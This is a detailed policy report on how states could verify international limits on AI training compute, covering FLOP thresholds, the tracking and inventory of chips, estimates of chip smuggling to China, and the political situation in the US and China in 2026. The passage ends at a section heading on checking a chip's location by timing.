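# Verifying international limits on AI compute through energy and chip monitoring

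## What a limit on AI compute is and what has to be checked

A limit on AI compute is a rule that caps how much computing anyone may put into an AI system, or how much computing capacity anyone may run without supervision. "Compute" means both the computing that AI chips do and their capacity to do it. Several research groups want states to adopt such a limit by international agreement, because they think that AI systems much more capable than today's could cause a catastrophe and that no state will hold back for long while its rivals press on. Verification is how a state that signed would check whether the others were complying. As of December 2026, no binding international limit on AI compute exists and nobody has run a system to verify one, so the evidence on how well verification would work comes from experiments on single methods and from estimates.

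### Why compute is the thing to limit

Training creates an AI model or changes an existing one. Chips process a very large body of data and adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Developers do both on AI chips, which are processors specialised for this work, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Chip types differ in speed, so analysts usually convert chip counts into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip from 2022. The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second.

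*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 chip can do at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the number format common in training, and a developer might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, one chip would need a little over 300 years to train R1, and 10,000 chips would need under twelve days. R1 was released in January 2025, and the leading companies now train on a larger scale.

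Ten thousand AI chips are hard to overlook. They cost roughly $300 million at the 2025 price given by Scher and colleagues, about $500,000 for sixteen H100s. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that they draw about 10 megawatts around the clock. The building that houses them needs cooling equipment that buildings of its size rarely have. Very few firms can supply the chips. Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins the logic to its memory. Three firms make that memory, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the lithography machines on which the most advanced factories depend. A verifier (the party that checks compliance) can therefore look for purchases, buildings and electricity demand. The other ingredients of AI progress are much harder to watch, since an improved algorithm, for example, fits on a memory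 stick.

Limiting compute is still an imperfect way to control AI. Algorithms improve, so a fixed amount of compute produces a more capable model each year, and a limit that covers the dangerous models today may miss them later unless the parties keep lowering it. Most chips that run AI can also train it, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the American non-profit where Scher and colleagues work, points out in its *Summary* of research on verification. A few companies sell chips specialised for inference, but MIRI thinks a determined state might be able to train on those too. An agreement that allows inference and restricts training therefore needs a way to check what the chips are doing, because outlawing a type of chip would not be enough.

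A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which an agreement bans an activity or requires monitoring of it. Drafters can set it in FLOP, to cap the total compute used in one training run, or in FLOP/s, to cap how fast a group of chips can work.

### Three ways to break the limit, and three tasks for the verifier

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, start from the principle that chips must be supervised wherever there are enough of them to break the agreement. They derive three tasks for the verifier: making sure that monitored chips do only permitted work, bringing every newly made chip under monitoring, and finding existing undeclared chips.

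Suppose an agreement bans training runs of the size that 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete in two weeks. One party has declared 300,000 chips in eight data centres, and its government decides to carry out such a run in secret.

It could use one of the eight. The operator, meaning whoever runs the chips, reports that the 10,000 chips in one hall are answering customers' requests, but trains the model on them instead. Every chip is in its declared location, so an inspector who only counts chips will find nothing wrong. Catching this violation requires some information about what the chips are doing, which can come from inspectors on site, measurements of power and network traffic, or rerunning a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match.

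The government could instead leave the eight data centres alone and divert new chips. Ten thousand chips might leave the factory with papers for a monitored site and end up somewhere else. Even perfect supervision of the declared sites would not help, so the verifier has to follow each chip from fabrication through packaging to installation in a rack.

The third route needs no new chips. The government bought 10,000 chips before the agreement took effect and omitted them from its declaration. They left the factory years before anyone was tracking production, and inspectors have no reason to visit the building that houses them. Somebody has to find that building through satellite images, electricity records or a tip from a person who works there.

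The tasks depend on one another. If the verifier tracks all new chips from the first day, it only has to search for stock that existed when the agreement began. But if some new chips escape tracking, it has to keep searching indefinitely, because the hidden stock can grow.

Koopmanschap and Barten regard the first two tasks as solvable with measures that others have already proposed, partly because each has a crude fallback. The verifier can have a monitored data centre's power cut if nobody can establish what the centre is doing, and the parties can halt chip production if nobody can account for new chips, since only a handful of factories would have to close. Finding hidden chips has no such fallback, and it gets harder as the threshold falls, because a smaller violation fits into a more ordinary building. Yet existing proposals are least developed on this task. Of the eight that Koopmanschap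 and Barten compared, seven provide for on-site inspectors and seven for a register of chip locations, but two include no method of searching for hidden chips.

They are optimistic about the first two tasks, but they say they assess only technical feasibility. They leave out legal and commercial obstacles and objections of sovereignty, and they do not model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. A power cut is a reliable fallback only if the state that owns the data centre allows it.

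### What kinds of agreement are on offer

Scher and colleagues have drafted the most detailed proposal. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above one compute threshold, require approval and monitoring for runs between that threshold and a lower one, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Any group of chips with more capacity than sixteen H100s would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The draft also restricts some research on algorithms, because better algorithms could otherwise improve models without exceeding the compute limit. The restrictions would last until developers can safely build superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), which could take decades.

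Scher and colleagues want an agreement that includes both the United States and China and is enforced in other countries too, because they expect little from a halt by either country alone or by just the two. An American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years. The researchers acknowledge that under such an agreement the world would forgo useful AI capabilities, the United States would give up its lead, and secrets might leak through inspections. They also say that the political will for it does not yet exist.

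Two other proposals from 2025, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, likewise combine a ban on the largest training runs with a licensing tier below it. The proposals agree on the form of the rule, but those that name a figure for the ban differ by a factor of a thousand.

A mutual pause is a ban on large training runs that all parties observe until a set date or until a condition is met. In 2025, Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues published a plan for a "pause button", a set of controls on chips that would let governments stop dangerous training. The plan includes caps on chip production and chips that need a licence in their firmware to run. A pause is easier to verify than a permanent system of permits if operators switch their chips off, because an inspector can confirm that a machine has no power. But few governments would switch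 off the AI services their economies already use. If inference continues during the pause, the verifier must still distinguish it from training.

The mildest kind of agreement allows large training runs but requires the parties to declare them in advance. In the literature it appears mostly as part of stricter plans. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four require an authority's approval before training starts and five require reports on the use of compute. Under a pure declaration rule, any undeclared large run is a violation, whatever its purpose, and the verifier compares what the operator announced with what the chips did. Such a rule is less demanding politically, but it doesn't shorten the search for hidden chips, because a state that wants to conceal a run will not use hardware it has declared.

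### Where politics stands in December 2026

Employees of leading AI companies have asked for tools of this kind. The Next Web reported in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* that 1,134 of them published a letter entitled "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. The number of signers later rose to 1,224. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. They did not ask for a slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz, who endorses the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that it is about preparing for future coordination.

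Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, went further in September and called on companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed, but Beijing did not. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fear-mongering" and confrontation would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). An editorial in the state-backed newspaper Global Times, quoted in Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*, accused Amodei of trying to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. China has its own diplomatic programme, which includes a proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. In Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026), the ministry described the aim as consensus through dialogue and an open, non-discriminatory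 environment for development, which is quite different from a cap on compute.

At a summit in Washington in late September, President Trump and President Xi set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). (The fact sheet uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and, by Bessent's account, agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human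 control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains that understanding.

None of this obliges either state to say where its chips are. Trump has also spoken against the openness that verification would require. "I'm not looking to open it up," he told reporters after the September summit, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In the same remarks, he put the American lead at a year or more and said the country would not be "putting on brakes". VOA reported that he said at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

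Washington has produced a voluntary, domestic agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on 29 September. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists its four layers: internal controls on models, a company team that checks the controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. None of the four limits compute, and no foreign state is a party. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former member of the US government's committee on foreign investment objected that the wording is too loose for anyone to hold the companies to, because they only state what they "believe" each company "should" do.

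Amodei's newest plan also mainly concerns American law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on the use of AI to build better AI, and rules to pace the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to train its successors, as The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reported. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants coordination with China on safety and strict controls on chip exports to it. That combination may be hard to negotiate because Xi wants the United States to loosen those controls, according to The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026).

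Some members of Congress want more than Amodei does. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The podcast host Rob Wiblin thinks the Democrats' large victory in the November elections improves the prospects of some AI legislation. But a president who opposes binding rules can veto them. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate, where the Democrats will hold 56 seats, and 290 in the House, where they will hold at least 250, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. He thinks stricter export controls and action against chip smuggling could pass with support from both parties, and that they would strengthen the US negotiating position if it ever sought an AI treaty with China.

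## Writing a limit that can be measured

If governments negotiate a limit, they will have to choose what to count. Ideally they would cap what AI systems can do, since the danger comes from their capabilities. MIRI's researchers settled for compute, as they explain in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, because developers can estimate it before a training run starts. Developers learn what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late to contain. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, likewise call training compute the most suitable measure currently available for identifying models that deserve scrutiny.

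A numerical limit also leaves less to argue about than a verbal one. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

### What the verifier has to observe

To enforce a cap on total training FLOP, the verifier needs to know which chips a run used, for how long and how heavily. It also has to account for the other chips, in case some of them contributed. The parties need a rule for counting operations, because chips perform them faster on numbers with fewer bits. Scher and colleagues would count operations either at face value or converted to the common 16-bit format, whichever gives the higher total, so that a developer gains nothing by switching formats. Their definition of a training run includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches for good training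 settings. Even a perfect count doesn't measure the quality of the data and algorithms, which can allow a model to outperform one that took more FLOP to train.

A cap on FLOP/s at a site is easier to verify, because the verifier has to establish what chips are there and how they are connected, but not what they are computing. But a small cluster can complete a large run given enough time, and an operator can spread chips over several sites. President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded, required reports on single data centres with fast networks and a capacity of 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The law firm Fenwick, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, pointed out that developers might train frontier models on dispersed hardware without triggering such a rule. Scher and colleagues try to close this gap by defining chips as one cluster if they are in the same place,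 if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on a job together.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) considered two further measures: how fast chips can access their memory and how fast they can exchange data. Both affect how much of its nominal speed a cluster can use. But the researchers found them too complex and variable to serve as a trigger, and would keep them for secondary checks.

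Counting chips is easier still. A count in H100-equivalents is a FLOP/s limit in another unit, with the same weaknesses. Scher and colleagues found no clear distinction between AI chips and other advanced processors, so their rule covers any collection of processors that exceeds the limit and could be configured for AI.

Inspectors could check a limit in megawatts with little more than an electricity meter. However, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that more than 80% of the electricity that data centres use goes to work other than AI, so the limit would mostly restrict computing that the agreement isn't aimed at. The amount of computing that chips do per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that pace, a site with a fixed power supply could do about ten times as much computing after five years without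 exceeding the limit. Power seems more useful as evidence of how much computing a site did than as the quantity to limit.

Drafters could also cap the share of compute that a developer spends on research, which would slow the search for better methods without restricting services to customers. The verifier would then need to know the purpose of every job, which is hard to establish because a model that is generating text may be serving a customer or producing training data for its successor. A cap on share also favours large companies, because 10% of a million chips is 100,000 chips. None of the four proposals that name thresholds uses this kind of cap. The closest is from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, which suggests regulating developers whose yearly spending on AI research or compute exceeds some amount. Auditors could check that figure at a private company, but they could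 not use it to determine the size of any single training run.

### From FLOP to chips and days

The time a training run takes is its total FLOP divided by the product of the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip and the utilisation, which is the fraction of peak speed the developer achieves. The table assumes 40% utilisation, as in the estimate for DeepSeek-R1, and a peak speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second per chip, which Scher and colleagues use to define an H100-equivalent. Under these assumptions, ten thousand H100s do about 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP a day.

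| Total training compute | 10,000 H100s | 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 42 minutes | 18 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.9 days | 5 years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 29 days | 50 years |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 293 days | 500 years |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 8 years | 5,000 years |

The result depends on the assumptions. Scher and colleagues assume a violator would use 8-bit numbers, which roughly doubles an H100's speed, and reach 50% utilisation. Sixteen chips would then need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring starts, and two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the ban starts. They set the limit for unmonitored clusters at sixteen chips because two years would be impractically long.

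A limit on total compute defines the violation, and a limit on computing speed determines how long someone without permission would need to commit it.

### Why the proposals differ a thousandfold

Koopmanschap and Barten collected the thresholds from the proposals they compared. Four of the eight name figures.

| Proposal | Ban on training above | Supervision of training above | Limits on speed or cluster size |
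|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ FLOP for further training of older models | 10²² FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s; licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban above 10²⁰ FLOP/s; reporting above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

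The 10²⁵ FLOP figure for Al Ramiah and colleagues is the least firm, because they mention it as an example of the ceilings cited in regulatory proposals.

The proposed limits differ mostly because they are meant to do different things. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre set the cap above the compute used for any model that existed at the time. He intends it as a backstop against superintelligence and relies on legal liability and licensing for systems below it. Scher and colleagues want general AI to stop advancing altogether, so they put the ban slightly below the models near the frontier in 2025. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars, and the largest runs that year used roughly 500 times as much compute.

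Scher and colleagues had two further reasons to set a low limit. They expected one or two years to pass before any agreement took effect, and better algorithms would make a run of 10²⁴ FLOP more productive by then. Also, nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system requires. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake. It concedes that its own figure is also a gamble, because 10²⁴ FLOP might be enough for superintelligence. People could keep using every model that existed before the agreement, which would reduce the burden of such a low limit.

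A higher limit would be easier to monitor, because a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more conspicuous than a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000. MIRI acknowledges this but gave it little weight, even though it doubts anyone could reliably monitor clusters as small as its draft requires.

The thousandfold gap also comes partly from comparing only one column. Miotti and colleagues ban speeds above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about the speed of 10,000 H100s. If that cap applies to whole clusters, the largest legal cluster would take eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP and could do little more than 10²⁶ in one year. For a run of realistic length, their limit would then be about a hundred times looser than Scher and colleagues' limit. Aguirre's speed cap does not tighten his ban in this way because it applies to inference, according to an appendix on the Keep the Future Human website.

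An author's proposed limit can also change. In *Taking control* (2023), Miotti and Akash Wasil recommended an initial ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of the figure that Miotti and colleagues proposed in 2025.

The supervised tier also needs a sensible threshold, because the threshold determines the verifier's workload. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Under Miotti's or Aguirre's scheme, an authority would have to supervise all future training runs above that level, while Scher and colleagues would forbid them.

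### What wears a fixed threshold down

Algorithmic efficiency is the capability that a developer gets from each FLOP. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model as good as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would need 10²⁴ FLOP about fifteen months later, so the strictest proposed ban would already permit a new model as good as R1. The thousandfold gap between the proposals equals a little over six years of progress at the same rate.

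A factor of three a year is probably too low for 2026. MIRI says that more recent data point to a much faster trend, though it gives no figure. Progress also comes in jumps that the average doesn't show. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A jump like that could undermine an agreement with little warning. AI systems that do AI research could also speed up progress, which Amodei's proposed waiting period is meant to slow.

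Faster chips don't change the meaning of a FLOP limit, but they let a developer violate it with less hardware, power and money. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing per dollar improves about 1.3 times a year, alongside the 1.6 times per watt. These are historical rates from 2024. Together with better algorithms, the gain per watt cuts the power needed to train a model of a given capability almost fivefold each year. Three years after a training run that used 10,000 H100s and drew 10 megawatts, a developer could get the same result in the same time from about 370 H100-equivalents drawing 90 kilowatts, far below the size at which satellites reliably find a data centre.

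Distributed training, which splits a run among separate sites, mainly weakens limits on the capacity of a single site. It used to be difficult because chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data. Al Ramiah and colleagues report that researchers at Google DeepMind showed in 2025 how to train with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously needed, at comparable performance. Scher and Thiergart argue that even if spreading a run on 100,000 H100s over twenty data centres added 30% to the cost, a state determined to break an agreement could easily afford it.

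The same reasoning applies at the smallest scale. One cluster of sixteen H100s needs five years for 10²⁴ FLOP, but eighteen such clusters would need about 100 days if splitting the work did not slow it down. Under Scher and colleagues' definition, the eighteen would count as a single illegal cluster. To enforce that definition, though, the verifier would have to discover that eighteen small sites were working together, when nobody has to declare any of them.

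A cap on new training runs also does not cover models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many of them, which no agreement can recall. Post-training, which is any training after the initial run on a large body of data, can make these models more capable. Scher and colleagues therefore set a separate ban at 10²³ FLOP for post-training older models. Under the assumptions of the table above, 10,000 H100s would reach that threshold in seven hours, and an unmonitored cluster of sixteen would reach it in six months. Miotti and colleagues would instead require a licence for any modification that increases a model's capabilities, whatever the compute. That covers more cases but requires measuring capabilities, which compute thresholds were supposed to avoid.

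Inference is the hardest gap to close. Since OpenAI's o-series of 2024, developers have built models that give better answers when they compute for longer on each request, so the owner of a legal model can gain capability without any training. Aguirre's cap on inference speed addresses this directly, but at 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s at full speed, it would restrain only enormous deployments. A tighter cap would require the verifier to watch many more running copies, and Scher and Thiergart note that small models already run on a laptop. MIRI lists the effect of post-training and inference compute on performance as an open uncertainty and gives no annual rate for either.

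### Lowering the threshold or slowing the research

The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP and lets the European Commission revise it without a full vote of the Parliament. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel lower the limit whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of capability tests with less compute than any model before it. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the agreement's technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council approved it, and either the United States or China could block approval.

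Lowering the threshold works for a few years at most. If the compute needed for the same capabilities falls threefold each year, a ban that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP has to fall to about 10²² FLOP after four years. The limit on unmonitored clusters has to fall at the same rate, from sixteen H100s to one in two and a half years. Soon afterwards the agreement would apply to ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and say it would be wrong to try.

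This is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well. Under their draft, training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques from an approved list, and inspectors would read the code before a run began. Finding forbidden research elsewhere would depend on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

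They also call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea", and a ban would have practical problems too. A new algorithm leaves no trace that a satellite or a power meter could detect, so the verifier would depend almost entirely on people. The small number of experts is an advantage only while humans do the research. MIRI warns that the ban would become harder to verify if AI systems that can do the research were widely available. A research ban would also not address improvements in chip efficiency.

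How far a research ban would slow the fall in the limit on unmonitored clusters is unknown, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave the question to future work. Even a ban that some researchers evaded could matter a good deal. If it cut the yearly improvement in algorithms from a factor of three to a factor of one and a half, the limit would take nearly seven years to shrink from sixteen H100s to one. A schedule of lower thresholds cannot provide that delay by itself, because it only keeps pace with progress. But an imperfect ban would still need such a schedule, and the verifier would need some way to learn how fast algorithms were improving in secret. Scher and colleagues hope to get part of that information from the medium-sized runs they would monitor, where unexpectedly capable models would be a sign that somebody had continued the research.

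## Counting chips and following them from factory to data centre

Whichever unit the drafters choose, the verifier needs an inventory of existing AI chips, with an owner and an address for each one. Scher and Thiergart would build it mainly by tracking the chips, because they expect that to be more reliable than looking for secret data centres. Distributed training lets several small sites work as one large one, so a list of large buildings would miss some of the relevant capacity. Chips are also more directly tied than buildings to the activity that an agreement restricts.

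### How the inventory would work

On joining the agreement, each party would declare its chips by type, owner and site. International inspectors would then visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that no chips were removed unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart think such inspections could start immediately, because they need access but no new technology.

Auditors could check the declarations against production records. An AI chip is a package containing logic dies, which do the computing, and usually stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed them data. A packaging plant mounts both on a shared base. A chip maker that hid part of its output would therefore need its suppliers to falsify their books by matching amounts. Auditors would only have to compare the accounts of a handful of companies, chiefly TSMC and the three memory makers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Epoch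 AI, which researches trends in AI, already does a version of this with public data. Its *AI chip components documentation* describes how it compares the components implied by its sales estimates with analysts' estimates of what suppliers can deliver.

The method gives a rough answer even without cooperation. Epoch AI used it to estimate how many AI chips the Chinese company Huawei would make in 2026. It found that stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory would be enough for 430,000 chips of an older model. Chinese high-bandwidth memory would be enough for 240,000 chips of a newer model, and newly smuggled memory for another 80,000 chips. A further 750,000 chips would use a slower kind of memory that China makes in quantity. The total of 1.5 million matches the number that Huawei expected to ship, as reported by the Wall Street Journal. However, the 750,000 figure comes from a press report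 of Huawei's plans and not from an independent count of memory, which makes the match weaker evidence for the estimate.

The verifier would keep a record of new chips from the factory to the rack. Koopmanschap and Barten see no cluster size at which such tracking suddenly fails, but they note that theft in transit becomes easier when a violator needs fewer chips.

A registry of owners would quickly cover most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Registering the owners of the remaining 29%, who include dozens of smaller cloud companies, would take most of the work.

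Inspectors would have to count chips repeatedly and compare their counts with trade records. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only 86,000 at its sites, according to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The comparison showed a gap of 50,000 chips but not where they were, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none of them reached China. One visit at installation would not be enough. Nvidia sent staff to inspect the site of another order in the study because the order was so large, at $120 million, but Epoch AI still lists its 2,400 chips among those smuggled.

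Owners also sell and retire chips. Koopmanschap and Barten would refuse transfers out of the monitored system by default. A sale within it would need a new registry entry and a count at both ends. Disposal is hard to track from outside. To estimate the fleet of CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, Epoch AI had to assume that CoreWeave had retired about half of its 17,000 chips from 2022 during the following year. A verifier could not rely on such an assumption, since a retired chip may still run. Inspectors would have to watch scrapped chips being destroyed or keep them in the registry.

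### The chips without a known owner

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* is the closest thing to a world inventory of AI chips today. It estimates how many chips the main suppliers delivered from 2022 to the end of 2025 and who bought them. Koopmanschap and Barten read it as covering 20.2 million chips and assigning 15.7 million of them to specific companies. Another 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers, whom Epoch AI treats as one group, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder and leave around a million chips unaccounted for, which they take as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

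A million is too many for any of the proposed limits. At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier, a million H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 42 minutes and 10²⁷ FLOP, the loosest proposed ban, in 29 days. To rule out a secret month-long run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the verifier would have to be sure that nobody was hiding 1,000 H100s, or one chip in 20,000. A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP could be verified with a much larger error, since someone with 100,000 hidden H100s, half a percent of the total, would need almost ten months to break it.

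The ownership of the 15.7 million traced chips is also an estimate, since nobody followed them individually. Epoch AI started from Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, divided that half among them using analysts' estimates, and adjusted the result to fit the companies' capital spending. For 2025 it moved Amazon's share up by one percentage point and Google's down by one. One percent of Nvidia's sales that year was about 45,000 chips, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than a day. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had identified the facilities housing only 15% of the 20.2 million chips, although it was looking only for large sites.

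A verifier with legal powers could demand invoices and serial numbers, whereas Epoch AI had to infer shares of revenue. The gap of 4.5 million therefore reflects the limits of public information more than the limits of what an inspectorate could find. Even with these powers, some chips would be in warehouses or on lorries on the day of the count. Nvidia alone held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, and installation can take weeks or months after delivery.

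The count will soon be out of date. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips in 2026. Together with Huawei's 1.5 million, these would raise the total above 27 million, before adding new chips from Google, Amazon and AMD. If the share without a named owner stayed at 22%, more than six million chips would have no named owner. Total compute is growing faster than the number of chips. Nvidia's chips for 2026 amount to about 23 million H100-equivalents, roughly the world's stock at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing capacity that suppliers sell each quarter doubles about every nine months.

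This growth helps inspectors. If production continued under an agreement and they tracked every new chip, after a year or so their records would cover most of the world's compute, even if they had found none of the old chips. The old chips would still pose a risk, though, because a thousand untracked H100s can train the same model whether the world has 20 million other chips or 200 million.

### The evidence from smuggling

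US export controls on advanced chips, in force since October 2022, provide the best evidence on how many chips go missing under today's commercial and legal checks. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The case concerns the server maker Supermicro, and prosecutors allege that Nvidia chips worth $2.5 billion went to a front company that was redirecting them to China. According to Epoch AI, however, the indictment explicitly says only that servers worth $510 million arrived there. In November 2025 the department had indicted three Chinese nationals over shipments through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, but a plea deal in another case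 indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China.

Epoch AI estimated the total smuggled to China in two ways. For the first, it listed twelve cases on the export side, involving about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost nine-tenths of that compute. Epoch AI reduced the figure to allow for false allegations and for chips that may never have arrived. It then scaled the result up for undetected cases, assuming that between 10% and 80% of the smuggling had been detected, with 25% as the middle value. This gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. For the second, it multiplied the number of Chinese vendors that journalists had found by a plausible range of yearly sales and added an allowance for chips that bypass vendors, which gave 700,000 H100-equivalents.

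Combining the two gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's. Much of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. Its middle value draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it is unknown whether chip smuggling resembles either.

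Earlier estimates were lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. The stock sellers reported implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though the researchers called these data patchy and likely unreliable. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the CNAS figure to 2025. The table gives the estimates in H100-equivalents, with 90% intervals in brackets.

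| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | CNAS figure | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The agreement between them adds only a little confidence, because Epoch AI's model of the Chinese market also follows CNAS. Customs records are a more independent source. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference is consistent with smuggling worth more than $3 billion. A verifier could easily run the same comparison for every pair of countries, though it would miss shipments that neither country recorded.

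An agreement would do better than export controls against private smugglers, but not against a government that wanted a hidden stock for itself. Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so vendors can advertise, and the police have no reason to stop them. A government that joined an agreement would have to outlaw the trade. People who already hold smuggled chips would still have little reason to declare them unless the agreement protected them from punishment.

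Paying informants might help uncover some of these chips. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the US Senate has passed a bill that would give whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines collected in smuggling cases, and has sent it to the House.

### Checking a chip's location by timing

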